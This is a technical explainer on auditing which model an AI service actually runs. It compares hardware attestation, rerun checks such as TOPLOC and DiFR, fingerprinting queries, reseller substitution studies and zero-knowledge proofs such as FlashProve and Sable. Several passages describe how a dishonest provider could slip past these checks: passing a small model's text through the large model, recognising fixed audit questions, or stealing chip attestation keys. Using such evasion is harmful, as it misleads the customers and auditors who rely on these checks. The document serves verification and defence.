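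Another parent asks a different company's model to reword the advice. If a quarter of the original word choices survive, the count of green tokens would fall to about 215, compared with the 200 expected by chance, and *z* to 1.5. About one in 15 unmarked passages scores that high, so the first company's detector would not report a watermark.

The second company's detector may well find that company's watermark, because its model chose most of the words. That result would be correct, but it could easily mislead a journalist into blaming the second company for the medical advice. FlashProve can't connect the new wording to the first model, because that model never produced it. A proof from the second company would show only that its model produced this wording when given the original post.

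That input is still the best lead. If the second company kept its log, the log contains the original post with the first company's watermark. The investigator can find that watermark with the first company's detector and then ask the company for a proof. The first company can look up the earlier request in its own log and prove which weights answered it, which identifies the model that first recommended the aspirin.

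The investigator can't complete this chain if either company has deleted its log, or if the parent reworded the post by hand, which leaves no second company to ask. The first company might still find the original reply if it kept its outputs and could search them by meaning as well as by exact words. But many posts give similar advice about fevers, so a close match alone wouldn't show that this parent started from that reply.

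## Which other methods can identify the model behind a service?

Watermarks and content credentials can link a text to a company, but an auditor usually knows the company already and wants to know which model it is running. Besides asking for FlashProve proofs, the auditor could rely on a statement signed by the server's chip, rerun the model, compare the service's replies with those of a trusted copy, or collect signed records from the provider. The choice depends mostly on whether the auditor has the model's weights and how far the provider will cooperate.

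### A signed statement from the chip

Hardware attestation uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. If the hospitals' auditor wanted to know what a provider's server was running, the check would go roughly like this:

1. When the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads. That software calculates a hash of the weights before using them.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
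3. The chip signs the number and the hashes with its secret key.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hashes with those of the software and weights it tested.

The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the server's owner normally can't read or change. The software can create an encryption key there and include it in the signed statement. Customers who encrypt their requests with that key know that only the measured software can read them.

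This method works with floating-point arithmetic, random sampling and long inputs because the model runs as usual. It also shows what was running on a server at the time, which a FlashProve proof can't do.

The protection slows a busy chip only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports a test on one H100 running a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request it reduced output by 15%, but a busy provider rarely uses a chip that way. A model spread over several chips may slow down more, because the chips also have to protect the data they send each other.

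The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, whose certificate is the only reason to believe the signature. The auditor also has to know what the measured software does. The hashes could all match even if the software was written to forward every tenth request to another server, so somebody has to read the code, which is much easier if it is open source.

Attackers also have a reason to steal the chip's key, because anyone who has it can sign a statement that a server is running the approved software when it isn't. In 2025 several research groups published physical attacks on the protected areas of server processors. By attaching fairly cheap equipment to a server's memory, they could recover secrets, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Nvidia's protected GPUs rely on a protected processor in the same server, so these attacks matter for AI models too.

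Chip makers generally don't promise protection against people who can open the machine. That is reasonable when the threat is an intruder on the internet, but an auditor has to guard against cheating by the provider, which may own the building and be able to open the machines. An auditor could ask the provider to rent its servers from a separate cloud company, so that cheating would require that company's help.

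### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights can rerun a request and compare the two replies. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic will often make them differ even if the provider is honest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* tested 100 questions with greedy decoding, and the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same software answered one question 1,000 times with greedy decoding and gave 80 different replies.

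*TOPLOC* allows for rounding by comparing numbers inside the model. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding changes large values less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes instead of 262 kilobytes for the layer's full output. The verifier runs the model over the finished text, which can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, and checks whether the values it gets are close enough to the provider's.

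In tests with four models and 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from a wrong one. It also detected every hidden system prompt tested, including one telling the model to advertise a vitamin supplement and another telling it to praise tacos. It was less reliable at telling 8-bit calculations from 16-bit ones.

A dishonest provider can get around TOPLOC by having a small model write the reply and then running the large model over the finished text once. This produces the right values, and TOPLOC checks only that the values fit the text, not that the large model chose the words. The provider still saves money because running the large model over a finished text costs less than using it to write one.

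DiFR, which shares an author with FlashProve (Roy Rinberg), has a version called Token-DiFR that checks the choice of words too. The provider and the verifier must use the same seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices. Suppose the model scores "grey" at 2.0 and "overcast" at 1.6, which would normally give them chances of 60% and 40%. The software uses the seed to generate a random number for each word, say 0.3 and 1.1, and adds it to the word's score. The totals are 2.3 and 2.7, so it picks "overcast". If the provider's reply contains "grey" instead, the gap is 0.4. A gap of 0.01 would probably be due to rounding, but many gaps of 0.4 suggest that something else has changed.

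When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens from each, the test almost always scored a copy of the model rounded to 4 bits as more suspicious than an unaltered copy. It needed more text to detect smaller changes, for example roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when a provider had rounded only the model's stored intermediate results to 8 bits.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed values from inside the model, as TOPLOC does. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit rounding, so an investigator with only one short reply would want the provider to have saved these values.

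The auditor also has to decide how much variation to accept from honest providers. An unaltered copy of one Qwen model diverged so much when run on different software that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison.

They also tested five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. They used greedy decoding to avoid needing a shared seed.

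| Provider | Result |
|---|---|
| Groq | Close to the 16-bit original, as advertised |
| SiliconFlow | Close to an 8-bit version, as advertised |
| Cerebras, DeepInfra | Further from the original, probably in large part because of an older prompt format |
| Hyperbolic | Further from the original, cause unknown |

None of these results shows that a company used the wrong model. A good result also doesn't prove that a provider always runs the real model, because it could do so only for requests that ask for greedy decoding, knowing that auditors prefer it.

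The main obstacle to using TOPLOC or DiFR is that the verifier needs the model's weights. For Claude or GPT, this limits their use to the developer and anyone it trusts with a copy. They are still useful inside such a company. For example, DiFR checks for sampling errors like the one that made Anthropic's servers drop the most likely token in 2025.

### Test tokens the provider can't see

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes a test that doesn't require the verifier to run the model. The test builds on methods that let a provider run a model on an encrypted prompt without being able to read the prompt.

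The customer inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and sets the model to process them separately, so they don't affect the reply. The provider returns encrypted scores for every position. The customer decrypts them and compares the scores at the three test positions with a list that a trusted party calculated in advance from the real model.

On the team's measure, scores from honest reruns of the same model differed by at most 11. Scores from an 8-bit copy differed by at least 3,499, and those from a copy with one extra training step by at least 471. The team suggests accepting differences of up to 15 or 20.

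A provider that knew which tokens were the test could run the real model on those alone, but with a prompt of 100 tokens, it would have about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three positions. Hiding the test tokens also deals with the Volkswagen problem, because every request contains a test and the provider can't tell where it is.

The method works only if the weights are public and the trusted party builds the list correctly. The test adds very little computation, but running a model on encrypted data is slow. For a model with 7 billion weights, the team found that a variant of the method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof available to them, though they did not include FlashProve in the comparison. The method makes most sense for a customer such as a hospital, which might want to encrypt its prompts anyway and would then need little extra computation for the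 check.

### Comparing replies with the official service

Auditors without the weights can compare a suspect service's replies with those of a trusted one. Stanford researchers published an early example, Model Equality Testing, in 2024. The auditor sends both services the same prompts many times and measures how similar the replies are. If both run the same model, two replies from different services should be about as similar as two from the same service. The auditor then repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

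*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that Model Equality Testing and similar tests miss subtle changes. When a fifth of the replies came from a copy rounded to 8 bits, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance. Programs trained to recognise a model's style also did no better than guessing, scoring about 50% at telling rounded copies from originals, although in earlier work such programs had told entirely different models apart about 98% of the time. Exam scores were no more useful, since one version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU before rounding and 77.8% after.

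Some services report the probability of each token, which is much stronger evidence. But the auditor needs the model's weights to calculate what the probabilities should be, and a provider can stop reporting probabilities.

Newer methods cost very little. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask the model five simple questions, each requiring a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option. Suppose the official model picks 7 in 60% of its answers to one question. In 50 answers, the auditor would expect about 30 sevens, give or take three or four. If the suspect service gives only 20, it is probably running a different model or using different settings.

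An audit uses five questions, each sent 50 times, and the 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models the team priced. For those models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over honest services and 15 possible substitutes. It works on closed models because the auditor needs only the official service for comparison. However, a change to the system prompt or settings can make an honest service fail, and a dishonest provider could recognise the five questions.

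The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* estimates in advance how many requests an audit needs to reach a chosen error rate, because a fixed number may be too few for some pairs of models and more than necessary for others.

### How often do services fail?

Three studies published in 2026 tested companies that resell access to other developers' models. They give a rough idea of how common substitution may be in that market, though none used a random sample of services.

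Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of questions and matches the answers to a database of known models.

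In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 routing services that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and cheaper models often miss, and asked each question five times. They flagged a service if its accuracy for at least one model differed clearly from the official service's.

| Study | What it tested | Failed or flagged |
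|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers | 11 (46%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 10 routing services cheaper than the official one | 7 (70%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 10 routing services at the same price or higher | 2 (20%) |

Probably not all of the 11 failures among the 24 offerings (46%) were fraud. Four pointed to a model that normally costs more than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has little to gain from that substitution. LLMmap may have confused related models, although it wrongly rejected only 3% of honest services in a controlled test, and at that rate fewer than one of the 24 offerings should have failed by mistake. Alternatively, the reseller may not have had access to the cheaper model.

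LLMmap also passed some services that were clearly not equivalent to the official one. It correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions through the resellers, compared with 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

The worst result in Wu and colleagues' study came from a service that answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official service answered them all correctly. Cheap services failed more often than the others, but with only ten services in each group, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time.

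Results also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of service and model, seven gained or lost a flag. One service that charged the official price matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round but scored 25 percentage points lower in the second, so an auditor who tested it only in the first round would have passed it.

Passing the test is weak evidence against substitution by a good model. In simulations, the test detected the substitution 94% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Opus 5 in a tenth of replies, but only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra in a quarter of replies. These figures may be optimistic because the team chose the questions using the same substitutes.

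Billed token counts can give another clue. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They may have added long hidden prompts or inflated the count.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also reports silent model substitutions among ten commercial routing services. One of its tests is a 25-turn conversation in which the user states a preference and later changes it. If the service can't recall the new preference at the end, it may have dropped part of the conversation or switched to a weaker model. Tests that send each question separately would not detect this failure.

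### Signed records and disputes

A signed receipt can help expose a dishonest intermediary, but not a provider that lies. If OpenAI signed each reply together with the model's name and a hash of the request, a routing service could pass the signature on but couldn't forge one for a cheaper model's reply.

*AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of this kind and also covers services that alter requests or replies on the way. Each service signs a record of its change, so the customer can trace the chain back to the original. The records don't prove which weights the provider used, but a customer who trusts OpenAI and distrusts the reseller doesn't need that proof. The records would give that customer most of the protection with almost no computation. For this to work, developers would have to start signing, and customers would have to treat a missing signature as a warning.

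In a dispute scheme, two or more computers do the same job, and a referee steps in only if their results differ. *Verde* (2025) applies this to training. Each computer records hashes of its intermediate results. The referee uses these hashes to find the first operation where the results differ, then repeats only that operation. This can reduce the referee's work about a hundredfold compared with repeating a whole training step.

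Comparing hashes works only if all computers that run the model correctly get identical results, which is hard to ensure with floating-point arithmetic. *TAO* (2025) instead sets a tolerance for each operation, based on how much correct results normally differ between computers. The challenged party divides the calculation into slices, and the challenger reruns them to find one where the difference is too large. They repeat this within that slice until they reach a single operation. With ten slices per round, three rounds are enough to find one faulty operation among 1,000.

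The referee needs little computing power, but every computer that repeats the work needs the weights, and an honest provider must run at least one of those computers. If two providers both run the same cheaper model, their results match, so the referee is not called and the substitution goes undetected.

### Which method should an auditor choose?

If the weights are public, the auditor should usually rerun a sample of replies with a method such as DiFR. At the speed Anthropic measured for vLLM, reading 299 full-length requests with Llama 4 Maverick would take about 39 seconds of H100 time, while making FlashProve proofs for them would take about 48 minutes. The auditor would need to rent several chips to hold the model, but only briefly. Rerunning also works on floating-point models and long conversations. A proof is worth the extra computation mainly when many people without such chips need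 to check the same reply, or when they don't trust the auditor.

When the weights are private and the provider cooperates, hardware attestation is the most practical way to cover all the traffic. It adds a few per cent of overhead and handles requests of any normal length. A provider with physical access might steal a chip's key, so the auditor could also ask for FlashProve proofs of a random sample of short requests. Precise checks require the provider to serve the integer model. If it won't, it could let the auditor rerun replies on its premises, so that the weights never leave the building. The auditor would first have to compare hashes to confirm that these were the weights it had tested.

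An auditor of a closed model can test only its replies unless the provider cooperates. If the service under test is a reseller's, the auditor can compare its replies with those from the developer's own service for a few cents. The auditor should repeat the test on different days and vary the questions, because services change and a dishonest provider may learn to recognise a fixed set.

If the suspect is the developer, the auditor has no more official service to compare it with and can at best compare the developer's service with its own earlier answers. During the original audit, the auditor could collect 1,000 answers to each of Miao and colleagues' five questions, which cost less than a dollar for each of the four models they priced. It could then send 250 requests every week and look for a change in the answers.

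At the usual 5% significance level, an unchanged service would fail two or three of these weekly tests a year by chance. A 0.1% level would reduce this to about one false alarm in 19 years, but the test would miss more small changes. A genuine alarm wouldn't show whether the developer had replaced the weights, edited the system prompt or changed the decoding settings, so the auditor would have to ask the developer.

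## Could proofs become cheap and complete enough for routine use?

An auditor can already afford FlashProve proofs for a few hundred short requests. Routine use would require proofs for many more requests, including long ones, run with the models and settings that providers sell. Proofs have become much cheaper since 2024. Two systems published in November 2026, Sable and FlashProve-Next, address some of the gaps in FlashProve's coverage.

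### From thousands of times to tens

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved a calculation by the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. It took an Nvidia A100 chip 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, after a one-off 986 seconds to commit to the weights. A year later, zkGPT proved a calculation by a much smaller model, GPT-2, in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, about a hundredth as many as the Llama 2 model. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a proof of concept for a single token.

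VerInf, the first system to prove outputs from Llama 4 Maverick, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin. FlashProve takes about a minute for 1,024 tokens from the same model, which is roughly 900 times faster. In batches of 24, it is more than 5,000 times faster per token. Some of the speedup may come from hardware.

The table compares systems that ran different models by the time they needed per weight per token, a measure from Solberg. For mixtures of experts, this measure counts only the weights that each token uses.

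| System | Model | Chip | Tokens | Proving time | Seconds per billion weights and 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 30 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 6.3 |

The newer systems ran on faster chips. The RTX PRO 6000, for example, has 3.5 times as many processing cores as the A100. The systems also prove different things. zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights, while Sable doesn't, and FlashProve checks one token per request by default. Sable does worst on its mixture-of-experts model partly because some of the work, such as committing to all the weights, doesn't shrink when a token uses fewer of them.

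In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing zkLLM. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. An A100 running at half its rated speed would read 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model in about a third of a second, and zkLLM's proof took about 2,400 times as long. FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times is also relative to reading the input.

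Other systems appeared in 2026. DeepProve proves every token of a reply, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Gailly and colleagues report that checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, and that several machines working together can prove up to 1,855 tokens per minute. NANOZK proves each layer of a model separately, but its published tests used small models.

Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding in August and wrote that it had solved a problem people considered impossible. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* lists two limits that Attestable calls temporary: a maximum of 16,000 tokens and matrix multiplications that use whole numbers. Attestable made its measurements on one H100 and labels them alpha results.

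### Sable proves the whole reply

Sable covers two things that FlashProve leaves out, the random choice of tokens and the end of the reply.

To fix the random choices, Sable hashes the customer's random number together with the commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. The hash determines a number for each token. Suppose the model gives "grey" a weight of 600, "overcast" 300 and "damp" 100, for a total of 1,000. Numbers from 0 to 599 select "grey", 600 to 899 select "overcast", and the rest select "damp". If the number is 720, only "overcast" passes, even though "grey" was more likely.

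The proof also shows that the reply ended with one of the model's stop tokens or at the agreed maximum length. If an intruder removes a final warning, the shortened reply fails the check.

Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens, 16 times FlashProve's limit. Solberg measured the following on Qwen2.5-32B, with the chip priced at a public rate of $2.50 per hour.

| Request | Proving time | Cost | Size of proof | Time to check |
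|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 6.4 cents | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Four of 4,096 tokens together | 253 s | 4.4 cents each | 239 MiB for all four | 27 s for all four |
| 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 28 cents | 346 MiB | 40 s |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model on software that Solberg wrote for it, and about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit floating-point version on SGLang, a widely used serving program. Sable's overhead is therefore not clearly lower than FlashProve's. Both comparisons mainly measured the time spent reading prompts, since each of Sable's requests had a long prompt and generated only 16 tokens.

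The provider also has to serve the integer model to all its customers, including those who never ask for a proof. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's software produced 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for the 8-bit version on SGLang. A provider switching from that version would need about 70% more chips, even before making any proofs. Better-tuned software could probably close some of this gap. A provider switching from a 16-bit version would not lose speed, since that version produced 196 tokens per second.

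Customers may also notice the change of model. On GSM8K, a school maths test, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. The score fell from 93.9% to 92.2%, mostly because answers in that style were wrong more often. More precise arithmetic in one part of the attention calculation would recover over a third of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-32B lost in predicting text. Solberg estimates that this would make proofs take 30% longer at 4,096 tokens and 68% longer at 16,384.

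The larger obstacle for most commercial models is that Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights. They also reveal parts of the calculation for every request in a batch, so a provider can't safely combine different customers' requests to get the lower price. Solberg plans to fix this with a second proof showing that the first would pass its check. The customer would receive only the second proof, which would be small and reveal nothing else. Solberg has built the part that handles hashing, but not the zero-knowledge part.

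### FlashProve-Next checks samples of the real calculation

Song takes a different approach that avoids the integer model. FlashProve-Next lets the provider serve its usual floating-point model and checks random parts of each calculation:

1. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens.
2. The server answers normally while extra software records intermediate results.
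3. The provider commits to this record, and random numbers then select parts of it.
4. For each selected part, the proof repeats the calculation from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded result is within the range that rounding allows.

For example, if the inputs give 2.500 and rounding could change this by 0.010, a recorded result of 2.506 passes and one of 2.560 fails. Rounding errors don't build up from one part to the next because each check starts from the recorded inputs. The proof also ties each part's inputs to the recorded results of earlier parts, so the provider can't substitute a correct but unrelated calculation.

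Checking a sample can't show that everything was right. At the default thresholds of 0.5, the proof allows a provider to skip or alter just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens. Stricter thresholds need more samples.

| Share that may deviate | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
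| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The 315 samples include 105 each from reading the input, generating the reply and choosing tokens. If half of one group is wrong, the chance that all 105 of its samples miss the errors is 1 in 2<sup>105</sup>. Song assumes a dishonest provider could make up to 2<sup>64</sup> private attempts, which would still give it only about a one in a trillion chance of escaping detection.

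Smaller deviations are also risky for the provider, but the proof doesn't rule them out. If 10% of the work were wrong, 105 samples would miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and a provider could make that many attempts in private. Private attempts are harder if an auditor supplies the random numbers. In that case, Song uses only 153 samples but accepts a higher chance of error, about one in a million.

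The method is poorly suited to finding small edits. If an intruder changes one token in a 300-token reply, 105 random checks have about a 30% chance of selecting it. Song excludes such tampering and focuses on cheating that saves the provider money, such as using a smaller model. Investigators looking for a single altered word in a program would need a different method.

### What Song measured

Song has tested most of the design on small models, but has not produced a full proof for a model of commercial size.

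| Test | Result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 153 samples | 570 seconds to make a proof, 8 MiB in size | The same test on a large model |
| Qwen3-4B, 6 samples | 273 seconds to make a proof | Enough samples for a strong guarantee |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one component | 1.5 seconds to make a proof | Hiding the weights and linking the proof to a reply |
| Honest calculations on five models | No false alarms in about 3.8 million checks | Other chips, and inputs chosen to cause failures |

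The proof for Qwen3-0.6B took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. This ratio understates the overhead relative to a busy server, because the test server was handling one request at a time. In another of Song's tests, ordinary serving software produced 356 tokens per second for a single request and 8,468 for 32 requests at once. Measured against the higher rate, the overhead could exceed 2,000 times.

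Serving costs rise much less than with Sable. Recording intermediate results reduced throughput on Qwen3-4B by 1% to 13%, with the largest losses on long inputs and busy servers. Providers also have to check their software settings. A default in PyTorch, a standard library for running models, caused rounding errors up to 39 times larger than the design allows, so an honest provider would have failed verification. Changing the setting and one other calculation reduced speed by 1% to 3%.

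Long texts leave a loophole because a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and many of those comparisons barely affect the result. At 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which comparisons to skip could avoid 33% to 37% of the computation without exceeding the rounding limits. Song treats this as the upper limit, since a real provider would have to guess which comparisons were unimportant.

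### Who would pay?

At Solberg's prices, ordinary inference for a 4,096-token request costs about 0.13 cents and its proof costs 6.4 cents. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model would save less than 0.13 cents in computing on that request. The customer might lose more than that, because retail prices include a margin, but paying 6.4 cents per request just to avoid being overcharged would make little sense.

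Before FlashProve appeared, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) described the overhead of existing cryptographic proofs as prohibitive in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* called such proofs infeasible for large models. FlashProve has shown that they are feasible, but the overhead is still a strong objection if the provider proves every reply.

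Suppose a service handles a million 4,096-token requests a day. Inference would keep about 22 chips busy and cost roughly $1,300 a day. The table shows what Sable's proofs would add.

| What the provider proves | Proofs per day | Proving cost per day | What the proofs give evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 1,000,000 | $64,000 | Each reply |
| One reply in 1,000, chosen at random | 1,000 | $64 | The service as a whole |
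| Disputed replies only | Perhaps 10 | 64 cents | Those replies, if the provider kept its records |

Proving every reply would take more than 1,000 chips running continuously, and customers would have to download about 140 terabytes of proofs. Proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 5% to the computing needed for inference. FlashProve-Next is further from routine use. Song relies on proving no more than 1% of replies, but proving a reply takes 103 times as much computing as inference, so even that would double a provider's computing.

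Proving only disputed replies costs the least, but it would do little to deter a provider from substituting a cheaper model, because customers rarely notice and so rarely complain. A harmful reply is much more likely to lead to a dispute. A provider could sensibly prove a random sample of replies and also keep records for disputes.

Some customers have reasons to pay for proofs other than checking whether they were overcharged. A bank might pay 6 cents for a proof before letting an AI system approve a $50,000 payment. A research group might pay for proofs of a sample of outputs to show that a year of experiments used the same model throughout.

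Companies that host openly published models could use proofs to stand out from less honest competitors. But rerunning those models is usually much cheaper than proving their outputs. That makes this a difficult market for Sable, which currently works only for models with public weights.

Proofs are more useful for closed models, where outsiders have no good alternative, but the developers of those models have mixed incentives to offer them. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* calls proof of the model version commercially useful and says developers also want protection against insiders and tampering. But a developer can get much of that protection by rerunning its own model, and offering proofs to outsiders creates evidence that customers could use in court. Developers of closed models will probably offer proofs widely only if large customers or governments insist.

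### What engineers still have to build

FlashProve's test model uses only 4% of its weights for each token, whereas a dense model uses nearly all of them. At the same speed per weight, proving a batch of 24 requests to a dense model with 405 billion weights would take about an hour and a half, instead of under four minutes. Ordinary inference would also need about 25 times as much work, so the overhead relative to inference might hardly change. Sable's results on models with 32 billion weights suggest that dense models are not a fundamental obstacle, but nobody has shown this at the largest sizes.

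**Long contexts.** The work of comparing every token with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the context length, and it already makes up about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens. If the pattern in Solberg's measurements continued, a proof for 131,072 tokens would take almost four hours on one chip, and one for a million tokens about nine days. The current software can't attempt either, because it runs out of memory at 32,768 tokens. Some newer models compare most tokens only with their recent neighbours, which would reduce the work considerably.

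An AI agent may call its model hundreds of times while it edits files, searches the web and runs programs. At Sable's price and speed for 16,384 tokens, proving 200 calls separately would cost about $55 and take 22 hours on one chip. Successive calls share much of their text, so a better system would avoid proving it again. Song tested the recording stage on a 20-turn session that grew to 18,506 tokens. Storing repeated material only once reduced the recorded data about tenfold, but Song did not prove the whole session. The tools would also need to sign their results, because the proofs don't verify the model's input.

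Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide it, partly to stop competitors from training on it. That reasoning is part of the input for every token of the visible answer. With FlashProve or Sable, the provider would have to reveal it to let a customer check the proof. FlashProve-Next can keep it secret. One of Song's proofs covered a 10-token visible answer, plus an 11-token system prompt and 116 tokens of reasoning that were both hidden from the verifier. An earlier version of the system took 65 minutes to make that proof on a consumer graphics card, whereas the model had generated the reply in under four seconds.
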